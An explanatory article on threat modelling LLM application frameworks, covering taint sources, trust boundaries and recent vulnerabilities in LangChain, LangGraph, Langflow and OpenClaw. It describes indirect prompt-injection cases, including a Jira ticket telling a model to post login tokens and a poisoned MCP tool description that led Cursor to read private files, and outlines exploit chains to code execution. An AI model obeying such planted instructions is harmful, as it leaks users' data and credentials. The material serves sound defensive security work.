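# Threat modelling for LLM application frameworks: taint sources, sinks and trust boundaries

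## Threat models, taint and the parts of an LLM framework

An LLM application framework is a software library of ready-made components that connect a large language model (LLM) to data, tools, stored state and other agents. Examples are LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the OpenAI Agents SDK. With one of them, a developer can write a program in a few lines of code that searches a company's documents, queries its database and sends email. The program also puts other people's text into the model's context, which is everything the model reads in one call: instructions, user messages, retrieved documents, tool results and tool descriptions. The program then puts the model's output into queries, messages and web pages. A stranger who wrote part of the context may therefore influence what the program does next.

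Security engineers look for such paths with a threat model, a structured account of what a team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it and whether that is enough.

### Threat models

That definition follows four questions. Adam Shostack, formerly of Microsoft, worked out their wording between 2006 and 2014 and explains them in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). The first, "What are we working on?", should produce a shared picture of the system, often a diagram. The second, "What can go wrong?", is deliberately plain so that people without security training can answer it. A team can answer the third, "What are we going to do about it?", by deciding to mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer a risk. The fourth, "Did we do a good job?", covers whether the exercise was effective and worth the time.

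Shostack dislikes paraphrases of the questions for practical reasons. For instance, "What are we building?" suggests that the team must analyse the whole system, including finished parts that would be expensive to change. Nevertheless, the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which Shostack wrote with fourteen other practitioners, asks whether the team did a "good enough" job. He grants that this wording helps beginners but objects that it is hard to say what "good enough" would be.

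An asset is something of value that the system must protect, such as customers' order records or customers' trust. An attacker is a person or organisation that would gain from harming an asset and has some means of influencing the system. A useful threat model lists those means, because a defence against somebody who can post a comment on a public page may not stop somebody who runs one of the program's outside services.

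A data-flow diagram shows a system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the data passing between them. The O'Reilly book chapter *Modeling Systems* traces these diagrams to the structured-analysis methods of the 1970s. Security engineers later added a symbol for the trust boundary, a place where data or control passes between parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives as examples the boundaries between the public internet and a private network and between separate operating-system processes. A call that crosses a boundary often needs a check on the caller's identity, and data that crosses may need validation before use.

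Microsoft engineers also devised STRIDE, a checklist of six threat classes. Spoofing is a false claim of identity, tampering is unauthorised modification of data, and repudiation is doing something and then denying it. Information disclosure leaks sensitive data, denial of service crashes or overloads a system, and elevation of privilege gives attackers rights they should not have. A team checks every element of the data-flow diagram against each class. Microsoft recommends the list mainly for novices and warns that it can miss design flaws that only someone thinking like an attacker would catch.

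### Taint

A diagram shows that data flows from a web form to a database. Whether the flow is dangerous depends on what the code does on the way, and taint tracking is a method for finding out. Three lines are enough to show it:

```
name  = web_form["name"]                                    # source
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"   # propagation
database.run(query)                                         # sink
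```

A taint source is a point where data that an attacker could have written enters the program, in this case the form field. The second line builds a new string from the tainted one, so the new string is tainted too, which is called propagation. The third line is a sink, an operation that can cause harm when an attacker influences its input. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the language of database queries, changes the meaning of the query. This flaw is called SQL injection.

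A sanitizer is a step after which tainted data can safely reach a particular kind of sink. For SQL the usual one is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the query with a gap in it and supplies the value separately:

```
database.run("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", name)
```

The database engine treats whatever the visitor typed as a name to look up. The parameterised query makes the input safe only for a particular kind of sink, in this case the database. If the program later writes the same name into a web page, a browser will still interpret it as HTML.

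Taint tracking provides much of the information needed to describe a threat. Microsoft recommends that each threat name the actor, any preconditions, what the actor does and the consequences for assets and users. For the three lines above, the actor is any visitor to the site, and the only precondition is that the form is public. The visitor types text that alters the query, and so reads or changes other people's records.

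Some taint trackers work while the program runs. Perl has marked outside input since at least 1989, at first only in scripts that run with their owner's privileges, and it blocks marked input from reaching dangerous operations. Other trackers analyse the source code without running it. When such a tracker reaches a call to code it cannot analyse, it needs a data-flow summary, which lists the inputs that influence the call's output. A call to a language model is an extreme case because the model consists of billions of learned numbers.

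Information-flow control is the broader technique of attaching labels to data and blocking operations whose inputs carry a forbidden label. Its persistent problem is label creep, in which labels spread to data that the labelled input did not influence, until the policy blocks too many operations.

### The parts of a framework, in the order data meets them

A document loader fetches material from an outside source, such as Google Drive, Slack or a folder of PDFs, and returns it in one standard format. A text splitter cuts each document into passages that fit the model's context. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. A vector store keeps the vectors for searching.

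The retriever takes a question and returns matching documents, usually the passages whose vectors are nearest to the question's vector. The whole technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. LangChain's *Retrieval*, a guide to these components, stresses that a developer can swap any of them without rewriting the program's logic.

The retrieved passages next go into a prompt template, which is text with placeholders that the program fills at run time. A placeholder accepts any text. One example in LangChain's guide downloads a file from the web and inserts it into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions at the start of the message list.

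The model call sends the finished list of messages to the model and receives a reply. An output parser converts the reply into a structure the program can use, such as a record with named fields. In LangChain, a developer can supply a schema describing the expected fields, and the framework validates the reply against it. An ordinary schema constrains only the form of the reply, so a string in the "address" field can pass validation even if it is somebody else's address instead of the customer's.

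A tool is a function or outside service that the model can cause the program to call. The model's reply contains the tool's name and arguments, and the framework executes the call. LangChain accepts any Python function as a tool, so exposing a function to the model takes almost no effort. Tools can also come from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools and data to LLM applications. The people who run these servers may have no connection to the people who wrote the application.

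Stored conversation state lets the program resume where it left off. LangChain's reference page for *create_agent*, the function that builds an agent, describes a checkpointer, which saves the state of a single conversation, and a store, which keeps data across several conversations and can keep it across several users. Text that one user typed may therefore appear later in another user's context.

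The agent loop ties the parts together. LangChain defines an agent as a model calling tools in a loop until a given task is complete, and each turn has the same steps:

1. The framework sends the message list to the model.
2. If the reply requests tools, the framework runs them.
3. The framework appends each tool's result to the message list and goes back to step 1.
4. If the reply requests no tools, the loop ends and the program gets the full list of messages.

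Step 3 matters most for security because it adds whatever a tool returned to the next context. Retrieval can happen this way too. The LangChain guide includes a tool of a few lines that fetches any web address the model names and returns the page's text. Strands Agents, another framework, also sends a tool's error information back to the model so that it can try something else, according to its *Agent Loop*. By default, a LangChain agent can run for up to 9,999 steps, none of which appear in the program text when a developer creates the agent with one function call.

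### Why instructions and data mix

The SQL example had a clean fix because a database engine can receive the query and the value through separate inputs. A model call has no equivalent, because the contents of all message roles and headings end up in one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, from which the model predicts the next one, even though they look separate to a programmer. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C therefore argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, since it leads web developers to expect an equally good fix.

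Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes a similar problem in telephone networks. Control signals travelled on the same line as voices, so a caller could control the switch by whistling the right tones. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, moved the control signals to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. Current language models have no such separate channel for commands.

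An LLM can mistake data for instructions even when there is no attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email client built on Microsoft's Phi-3-medium. The model was told to summarise some emails and never to act on requests inside them. One email, a friendly note about a team event, asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model called the function that sends email.

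To measure the problem, Zverev and colleagues write a model as a function g with an instruction argument and a data argument. They take a task s, some data d and a short extra request x (the probe), and compare g(s + x, d), where the probe is in the instructions, with g(s, x + d), where it is in the data. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would carry out the probe in the first case and only process it as text in the second. If a model just joined its two arguments, it would behave identically in both cases and its separation score would be zero.

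Nobody can compare full output distributions, so the practical version checks for a telltale word. In one test, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model carried out the probe. The score counts only cases in which the word appears when the probe is in the instructions. It is the share of those cases in which the word is absent when the probe is in the data.

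On 9,160 such test items, none of the models achieved high separation. Prompt engineering and fine-tuning either failed to help much or made the models less useful. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the definition is not outdated in the same way.

Developers have kept trying to add the missing boundary, either from outside the model or through training. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes several attempts, including spotlighting, which transforms untrusted text so that it looks less like an instruction, and Instruction Hierarchy, which trains models to prioritize higher-privilege instructions. Both aim to make failures less frequent. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but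 not a hard security boundary.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in any architecture that represents instructions and data the same way and enforces no separation between them. The argument combines three results: a shared representation prevents the model from reliably recovering where text came from, untrusted text enters the same attention computations that steer the output, and finite training cannot guarantee identical behaviour across infinitely many rewordings of a request. Even if the proof holds, it sets no lower bound on the failure rate and does not rule out perfect prevention in an architecture that enforces the separation.

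An attacker exploits the gap through indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in data the model reads change what the model does. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a program to score CVs, and a candidate who never touches the program hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people usually assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against Microsoft's GPT-4-powered Bing Chat and the researchers' own test applications. The routes it lists include a web page that a search retrieves, an email that an assistant processes, a poisoned document, and text that a user copies from the attacker's site. It also points out that an injection written into an application's memory can persist across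 sessions.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that adversarial data can do harm through tool arguments even when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, if a PDF gives a false contact address and the model copies it into an email's recipient field, the message goes to the attacker even though nobody injected an instruction. Taint tracking covers both this case and hidden commands, because in both, data that an attacker wrote reaches a sink.

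### The support assistant

The running example is a customer-support assistant for an online shop. The pseudocode is not specific to any framework, but each line corresponds to a feature of real frameworks.

```
 1  docs   = load_pages("help.example.com") + load_pdfs("customer_uploads/")
 2  index  = build_index(split(docs))
 3  def find_order(question):
 4      sql = model.write("One SQL query that answers: " + question)
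 5      return orders_db.run(sql)
 6  tools  = [find_order] + mcp_tools("mail-vendor.example")    # offers send_email
 7  prompt = template("You are a support assistant. Use these passages: {passages}")
 8  agent  = make_agent(model, tools, saved_state="conversations")
 9  def answer(customer, message):
10      passages = index.search(message)
11      reply    = agent.run(prompt.fill(passages), message, thread=customer.id)
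12      show_in_browser(render_markdown(reply))
```

Lines 1 and 2 load the shop's help-centre pages and PDFs uploaded by customers, such as receipts and warranty forms, into a single searchable index. Lines 3 to 5 define the order lookup, in which the model writes the database query itself. This pattern is established, and older LangChain documentation describes a retriever that internally converts a plain-language question into SQL. Line 6 adds the tools of an MCP server run by an outside mail company. Line 8 creates the agent and sets where it saves conversations, and lines 9 to 12 handle one customer message. The assistant writes its replies in Markdown, a light notation for links, images and formatting, which the program converts for the customer's browser.

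Suppose a customer asks when an order will arrive and wants the answer by email as well. Line 10 finds passages about delivery, and line 11 puts them into the prompt and starts the loop. The model requests `find_order`, a second model call inside that tool writes the SQL, and the database rows go back into the message list. The model then requests `send_email`, and the mail company's server returns a confirmation, which also goes into the list. A last model call produces the reply on the customer's screen. The question takes four model calls in total, and the saved conversation remains available when the customer next writes.

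## How convenience abstractions hide the path from data to prompt

In the support assistant, a customer's PDF reaches the model through five calls that the developer wrote: `load_pdfs`, `split`, `build_index`, `index.search` and `prompt.fill`. After any of them, the developer could add a line that prints the text, checks it or discards it. Frameworks can provide the same feature with fewer calls, which saves work but leaves fewer places to add such a line.

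### Distance

Distance is the number of steps between outside data entering the program and reaching the context, counting only steps that the developer writes or can inspect from the program's own code. The uploaded PDF has a distance of five. A step inside the library counts only if the program's own code can inspect the data at that step, for example through a logging hook. Being able to read the library's source code, which is open for most frameworks, is not enough. Distance is a working measure for comparing two versions of a program, not a standard metric, and a short distance does not by itself make a program unsafe.

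Suppose the developer wants the model to search the uploads whenever it sees fit, and replaces the search code with an extra entry on line 6:

```
tools = [find_order, search_tool("customer_uploads/")] + mcp_tools("mail-vendor.example")
```

The distance is now one. The framework still has to do all the work:

1. It lists the folder and opens each file.
2. It picks a parser by file type and extracts the text, including any text too small or too pale for a person to notice.
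3. It splits the text into passages.
4. It computes a vector for each passage and stores both.
5. When the model calls the tool, it compares the question's vector with the stored ones and keeps the nearest few passages.
6. It joins those passages into one string.
7. It returns the string as the tool's result, which the agent loop appends to the message list.

The first four steps run when the program builds the index. The other three run when a customer asks a question, perhaps weeks later, and that customer may not be the one who uploaded the PDF.

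LlamaIndex divides this work among three calls. `SimpleDirectoryReader` opens and parses the files, `VectorStoreIndex.from_documents` splits and stores them, and `as_query_engine` returns an object that retrieves passages, puts them into a built-in prompt, calls a model and returns its answer. If the developer wraps that object as a tool, the agent receives only the answer. By the time the answer reaches the agent's message list, the attacker's text has already been in the context of the query engine's model call.

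### Declared flows, joined text and automatic returns

Frameworks shorten the path from data to prompt through five mechanisms: declared flows, joined text, automatic return of tool results, permissive defaults, and objects that the library saves and rebuilds without the developer seeing it.

The support assistant reaches `find_order` through a declared flow, so no line of its code calls the function. Line 6 puts the function in a list, line 8 passes the list to a constructor, and the framework later calls the function with an argument that the model wrote. Many frameworks also use decorators, which are markers above a function definition that hand the function to a library. LangChain's `@tool` and the OpenAI Agents SDK's `@function_tool` turn a function into a tool this way. They use the function's name, parameters and explanatory comment to build the description that the model reads. A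 reviewer who follows ordinary calls from the web form will not reach `find_order`, and neither will an analysis program unless it can rebuild the missing links as an agent dependency graph.

Joining the text of several documents loses the record of where each part came from. In LangChain, every document that a retriever returns carries metadata, such as the file it came from. `create_retriever_tool` makes a retriever available to an agent, and by default it takes only the text of each document and joins the texts with a blank line between them. If a search finds one passage in the shop's returns policy and another in a customer's PDF, the model receives a single string with no reliable marker of which words came from the shop and which from the customer.

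A developer can supply a template that prints the file name above each passage, but the name is then just more text in the same string, and a customer's PDF can contain a line that looks the same. LangChain can also return the original documents to the program alongside the joined string. This preserves the text's origin for the developer's code, but a provenance-preserving interface would also have to carry it through to the model.

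Joining strings can also erase a boundary in storage. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Checkpoint-Sqlite package* describes a 2026 flaw in the stores where LangGraph keeps long-term data. Applications commonly use namespaces to keep customers' data apart, and a developer writes each namespace as separate parts, such as "memories" and "ann". The library joined the parts with a dot and searched for stored names that began with the result, so a search of Ann's memories also matched those of a customer called Anna.

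Tool results return to the model automatically unless the developer intervenes. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, `tool_use_behavior` defaults to `"run_llm_again"`, so a developer who keeps the default writes no step between a tool's reply and the next context. In the support assistant, the mail company's server returns a confirmation for each `send_email` request, and the whole confirmation goes to the model, although the program needs only the send status. A hand-written loop might pass on just a yes or no, which would keep the mail company's text out of the context.

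### Permissive defaults and rebuilt objects in LangChain

Recent flaws in LangChain, LangGraph and Langflow show the harm that permissive defaults and rebuilt objects can cause. In most of them, the data's path leads to credentials, databases or code execution rather than to the prompt, but the developer is just as unlikely to see the steps along it. Each flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

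To save an object or send it elsewhere, a program must serialise it, or turn it into text or bytes. Deserialising rebuilds the object and can run code while doing so. LangChain serialises with `dumps()` and `dumpd()` and deserialises with `load()` and `loads()`. In the serialised form, a dictionary (a set of named values) with the key `lc` represents a LangChain object.

In CVE-2025-68664, the serialising functions did not escape ordinary dictionaries that contained this key, so a user's dictionary could be serialised as data and deserialised as an object. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, explains that the damage depended on the defaults. By default, `load()` used to fill in secrets from environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. An attacker could name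 a variable in a marked dictionary, and the library would replace the dictionary with the secret. The attacker could also make the library construct any serialisable class in three trusted LangChain packages, and some of those classes make network calls or access files when constructed.

The `lc` key shares a channel with users' data. Unlike a prompt, the saved format has fixed rules, so the patch could add escaping. The patch also turned off automatic loading of secrets, restricted which classes `load()` accepts by default, and blocked Jinja2 templates, which can execute code.

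The advisory lists twelve ways for an application to be vulnerable, and several involve no visible call to `load()`. `RunnableWithMessageHistory` attaches a stored conversation to a model call. `astream_log()` and the first version of `astream_events()` stream output as the program produces it. A developer who used these streaming methods to show text sooner was also serialising and deserialising data that untrusted users could influence.

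According to the maintainers, the most common way to exploit CVE-2025-68664 was to use prompt injection to control extra fields in the model's reply, which the streaming code then serialised and rebuilt. The same structure also worked in ordinary user-supplied metadata, so an attacker did not need prompt injection.

Those three APIs were vulnerable again in CVE-2026-44843. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects*, traces the flaw to older code that could call `load()` with `allowed_objects="all"`. That setting allows every class on LangChain's trusted list, though not arbitrary Python objects. A streaming function or a chat history needs far fewer classes.

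Four conditions must hold before an attacker can use the flaw. In the support assistant, they would look like this:

- The shop's website accepts structured input, such as JSON, from customers.
- Line 9 passes that input on without first reducing it to a fixed form, such as a plain string.
- The attacker's nested dictionary survives inside the inputs or outputs that LangChain records for the run.
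- The program uses one of the affected APIs, which later rebuilds the recorded data.

Turning `message` into a plain string on line 9 would probably be enough to stop the attack.

The rebuilt object can be a message, which `RunnableWithMessageHistory` can store in the conversation and later include in the prompt. The attacker chooses the message type, so the model may treat the attacker's words as an earlier assistant reply or a developer instruction. The same release also fixed a gap in the secret-marker check that still let some crafted dictionaries avoid escaping.

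### From a history filter to running code in LangGraph

LangGraph's checkpointers save a conversation's state at each step. Suppose the shop adds a page where customers can search their old conversations, and the browser sends the name of the field to search and the value to look for. With one line of code, the developer passes these to `get_state_history()` as a filter.

Inside the library, the SQLite checkpointer turned the filter into a database query. OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-67644, shows that the code parameterised the values but pasted the field names into the SQL. Anyone who could choose a field name could therefore change the query. The advisory notes that people with this control probably already have legitimate access to the checkpoint database, and so might gain little. They could still bypass filters that an application relies on to keep users'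 data apart.

An attacker could also go much further, as Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, showed at Check Point Research. The path has four steps:

1. The attacker sends a crafted field name.
2. The altered query returns an extra row that contains a forged checkpoint.
3. LangGraph deserialises the checkpoint in every row it receives, including the forged one.
4. The deserialiser imports a Python module named in the data, finds a function named in the data and calls it, which lets the attacker run commands on the server.

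The deserialiser flaw has its own identifier, CVE-2026-28277. LangGraph stores checkpoints in MessagePack, a compact binary format, and had added an extension to restore Python objects from it. In GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), the maintainers describe the flaw as a way to worsen an existing break-in, since an attacker would first need write access to the checkpoint store. They knew of no practical way to exploit it in existing deployments.

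Porat's chain needs no write access because the forged row exists only in the query's result, not in the store. But LangGraph had fixed the SQL injection in December 2025, three months before it published this advisory, so an up-to-date installation could no longer be attacked this way. A team that read only one of the two advisories could reasonably have put off the repair.

The chain works only if the team hosts LangGraph itself, uses the SQLite checkpointer and lets users control the history filter. LangChain's managed service uses PostgreSQL and is not vulnerable. LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month by Porat's count, but we can't tell from that number how many applications meet all three conditions.

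CVE-2026-27022, which is not part of the chain, is a similar injection flaw in the checkpointer for Redis, another database. Kodem Security's *CVE-2026-27022* describes how the JavaScript version escaped neither names nor values, so a crafted filter could match every conversation in the store. In the shop's case, one customer could read the others' chats.

Since the fix for CVE-2026-28277, LangGraph has had a strict mode that rebuilds only approved types, but developers must turn it on. By default, according to the advisory, LangGraph logs a warning about an unregistered type and rebuilds the object anyway. Some customised setups can also bypass the list of approved types.

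### Langflow's automatic login

Langflow is an open-source tool for building LLM workflows, called flows, in a visual editor. Its components contain Python code, so the server must be able to run code that users supply, which gives anyone who can log in a great deal of control over it.

For years, Langflow logged everyone in automatically by default. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) describes how anyone who could reach the server over the network could get an administrator's token, valid for 365 days, without a password. Loose rules about which websites could contact the server also let an unrelated site steal a token from a visitor's browser. Automatic login is convenient for one person trying Langflow on a laptop, but it was also the default when somebody put the server on the internet.

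Automatic login also undid an earlier repair. Langflow had fixed CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in the endpoint where the editor sends code for validation, by requiring a login. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) explains how CVE-2026-9198 let an attacker get past that requirement by collecting an administrator's token and then submitting code with it. The validator ran part of the code it received, because Python evaluates decorators and default arguments as soon as it defines a function. A developer could easily assume that validating code does not execute it.

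Attackers could also run code through Langflow's public flows, which strangers may run without logging in, such as a demonstration chatbot. The address that served these flows accepted an optional replacement for the stored flow, including its Python code. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-33017, traces ten internal steps from the web request to `exec()`, Python's function for running text as code. Langflow ran the code while assembling the flow, before the flow started.

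An attacker needed a public flow, but automatic login let them create one. The advisory recommends that Langflow stop accepting replacement flows at that address. Requiring a login would not have been a sensible fix, since strangers are supposed to use public flows.

According to IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection*, Langflow's Python interpreter component allowed only the `math` module by default, but submitted code could still open files and import other modules. Python makes its built-in functions available to executed code unless the program explicitly withholds them, and Langflow did not withhold them. Automatic login also made the component available to anyone on the network.

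Attackers have exploited several of the Langflow flaws. BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* reports attacks soon after disclosure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rated exploitation of CVE-2026-9198 as "active", according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-9198 (GCVE-0-2026-9198)* (2026). Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate/code Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* reports attacks since at least June 2026 on CVE-2026-0770, a related flaw in the code validator. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* also reports attacks on CVE-2026-0768, another code validation flaw.

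CISA found no exploitation of the flaws in the other two frameworks. Its assessment of LangChain's over-broad allowlist dates from May 2026 (MITRE's *CVE-2026-44843*), and its assessment of LangGraph's deserialiser dates from March 2026 (MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277*). Porat reports no attacks that used the LangGraph chain. The absence of reports is weak evidence, but a difference from Langflow is plausible because a default Langflow server gave an attacker everything needed, whereas the LangChain and LangGraph flaws depended on choices made in each application.

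None of these attacks requires the attacker to deceive a model. A team that tests its assistant only with malicious prompts would probably miss most of them.

According to Langflow's *API keys and authentication*, official releases now disable automatic login by default, but an explicit setting from before an upgrade still overrides the new default. Disabling automatic login does not cancel sessions or keys that the server has already issued, so someone who collected a 365-day token before the change may still have access.

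### Is abstraction to blame?

The advisories record flaws that researchers found in popular libraries, and there is no matching record for private programs that do the same job by hand. They therefore do not establish that developers should write more of these steps themselves. Pasting a field name into a query is an old mistake that also appears in hand-written code. When the mistake is in a library, a single release can fix it in every program that upgrades.

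Hidden steps do not explain the Langflow attacks well either. Langflow stated plainly on an older documentation page that automatic login was on by default, and servers remained open anyway. The repairs also did not depend on showing developers more steps. For a related flaw, IBM's *Code Injection Vulnerability in Code Validation Endpoint* describes a fix in which the validator still compiles the submitted code but no longer executes it, which leaves the feature as convenient as before.

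Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, had a similar problem. Its mass assignment feature copied every field of a submitted form into a database record with one call, which saved the developer from writing a line for each field. A visitor could add fields that the form never displayed, and Rails copied those too. In March 2012, Egor Homakov exploited this weakness in GitHub's form for updating public keys. He added his own key to the Rails organisation and then pushed a file to the Rails project.

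Before Rails 4, developers could list the fields that visitors were allowed to set, but the list was optional. Since Rails 4, released in 2013, mass assignment still copies the whole form in one call, but it raises an error if the developer forgets to approve the submitted fields.

Some abstractions prevent flaws by hiding a step. When a Django template puts a visitor's name into a web page, Django escapes characters that a browser would treat as HTML, and it has done so by default since version 1.0 in 2008. The developer writes only a placeholder and has to opt out to insert raw HTML, for example by marking the value as safe. Before automatic escaping, developers had to escape the value at every placeholder, and forgetting once could let an attacker run a script in other visitors' browsers. Even with automatic escaping, a value that is harmless as page text may still be dangerous inside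 a script or as a link address.

Parameterised queries have a similar limit. They protect values, but a table or column name can't be passed as a parameter, so programmers still paste names into SQL. LangGraph's flaw was similar, because it passed values as parameters but not field names. It could have handled the field names safely, since SQLite accepts the path containing the field name as a separate value. A developer who called `get_state_history()` saw one dictionary and had no reason to suspect that its keys and values were treated differently.

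An abstraction's safety therefore depends on whether it keeps outside data separate from the developer's instructions until the operation that interprets them, and enforces that separation by default, not on how many steps it hides. Django does this for ordinary page text, but early mass assignment treated the visitor's choice of fields as the developer's. LangChain's serialiser treated a user's dictionary as one of its own records, and Langflow's public address accepted code from strangers who should have been able to supply only inputs.

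A framework cannot automatically escape values in a prompt template as Django does in its templates, although the two look reassuringly similar because both are text with placeholders. Django can escape a value because browsers follow fixed rules about which characters begin a tag, and language models follow no such rules. The framework can track each passage's origin as far as `prompt.fill` on line 11, and it can control what the program does with the model's reply. Between those two points, it cannot enforce the separation between passages from different origins.

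## Taint sources: who can write what the model reads

To find taint sources, a team works backwards from the finished context. For each piece of text, the team asks who can write it, whether the program authenticates the writer, and how long the text persists. These questions make up the writer test. A piece of text is a taint source if any attacker in the threat model can write it, even if none has tried yet.

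Authentication does not make text safe, because an attacker can open an account like anyone else, but it lets the shop trace text and decide who may submit it. The longer the text is stored, the longer after the attacker's visit it can still reach a model. Text that reaches a model may or may not change its reply.

### Why "our own database" is not an answer

It is tempting to answer the first question with the name of a system, such as "the internal database" or "our own documents". That names the place where the text is stored, and the text may have come from somewhere else. Suppose `find_order` returns this order record on line 5 of the support assistant:

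```
order_id       10482
status         dispatched
product        Rain jacket, size M
delivery_note  Please leave the parcel with the neighbour at number 9
```

The writer test has to be applied to each field separately, because different people and systems write the fields in a single order row. The shop's software generates the order number and the status. An employee wrote the product name, or an outside seller did if the shop lets others sell on its site. The customer typed the delivery note at checkout, perhaps without an account, and the note stays in the database for as long as the shop keeps the order. A database password limits who can connect, but not what customers type into the checkout form. When line 5 returns the row, the agent loop appends the note to the message list along with the status.

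Early threat models could miss attacker text inside private data. *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, a 2023 post by GTKlondike for the AI Village security community, shows users, websites and emails as external sources and puts internal documents and vector databases in a separate group of private data. The post treats that group as something to protect from unauthorised readers, and does not list attacker text inside it as a threat.

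In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) point out that a company's private collection may include wiki pages, shared documentation and material imported from third parties. The company controls the retriever, the model and the system prompt, but not everyone who adds to the collection.

Text is also copied between systems, and each copy makes the original writer harder to identify. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, describes an attack on a company whose Jira issue tracker automatically received support tickets from the public through Zendesk. The attacker submitted a ticket that told the model to look for login tokens and post them in a public comment. Jira was an internal tool, but anyone who could fill in a support form could write text that an LLM would read when an employee asked it to go through the issues. Applying the writer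 test therefore requires tracing copied text back to its first writer.

### How each kind of text enters

User messages enter through the call that runs the agent, on line 11 of the support assistant. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2025-5276, a flaw in Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to Markdown. With only a message and no poisoned document, a user could persuade the model to request a page that only the server should be able to reach, and the tool checked little more than that the address was not empty. Requiring users to log in would identify who sent a message but not always who wrote it, since people paste in text from elsewhere.

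Retrieved documents and web pages reach the model through document loaders, retrievers or tools that fetch pages. The shop may know which account uploaded a PDF. A secure connection establishes which site a web page came from, but not who wrote a particular review or comment on it. The retrieval-poisoning experiments below test this route.

Tool results enter the context when the agent loop appends them to the message list. The Jira attack used this route, and a hostile delivery note would too. A single result can contain text from many writers. If the model's SQL query matches forty orders, forty customers' notes enter the context together.

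Tool names and descriptions enter through the MCP client, the part of the framework that connects to MCP servers. When it connects, each server supplies the name, description and input schema of every tool it offers, and the client passes these to the model. The model never receives the tool's code. Shi and colleagues collected this information for 1,856 tools from 100 MCP server projects and found that the main description averaged 55 tokens and the parameter descriptions added about 100 more. Ten tools from one server could add more than a thousand tokens of third-party text to the context, even if the model never calls them.

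In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that used a poisoned tool description. The tool appeared to add two numbers, but its description contained instructions for the model to read private files and pass their contents in an extra argument. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, followed them. Users typically see a shortened description, while the model receives the full text. A server can also change the description after the user has approved the tool. Shi and colleagues assume that MCP servers are trustworthy, so their study does not show how often such attacks succeed, but they do add security guidance to tool descriptions as a defence.

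Messages from other agents enter when one agent calls another as a tool or hands over a conversation. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, name message injection and impersonation as attacks on this channel. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, demonstrated a related attack in which one agent read a hostile web page or file and reported on it to a coordinating agent, which had another agent run the attacker's code. The attack could work even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection. Under the writer test, anyone who could write something an agent has read is also a possible writer of that agent's messages.

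Some programs download prompt templates from a public collection, such as the one LangChain hosts. The downloaded text often becomes the system prompt, which gives the template's author the developer's authority. If the program always downloads the latest version, the author can change the text after the developer has reviewed it. In 2025, Noma Security described a flaw it called AgentSmith that let somebody publish an agent in LangChain's collection with settings that sent all its traffic through the publisher's server. People who tried the agent could expose their API keys and documents. A review of the prompt's wording alone would have missed this, because the harm came from a setting attached to the prompt.

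### Filenames, paths and error messages

Metadata can be a taint source, though developers rarely think of it as something that anyone writes. OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer, used to put the path of its working directory into the system prompt, presumably to tell the model where it was working. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27001* explains that OpenClaw inserted the path without cleaning it. Line breaks or invisible formatting characters in a directory name could make part of the name look like a separate line of the developer's instructions.

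The attacker had to get OpenClaw to run inside a directory with such a name. They could plausibly do this by publishing a code project or an archive that unpacks into one. OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026), the maintainers' advisory, gives the flaw a severity of 8.6 out of 10.

Since version 2026.2.15, OpenClaw has removed control characters, formatting characters and line separators from the directory path in the system prompt, so a directory name cannot start a new line there. Ordinary words in the name still get through, so whoever names the directory still writes a small part of the prompt.

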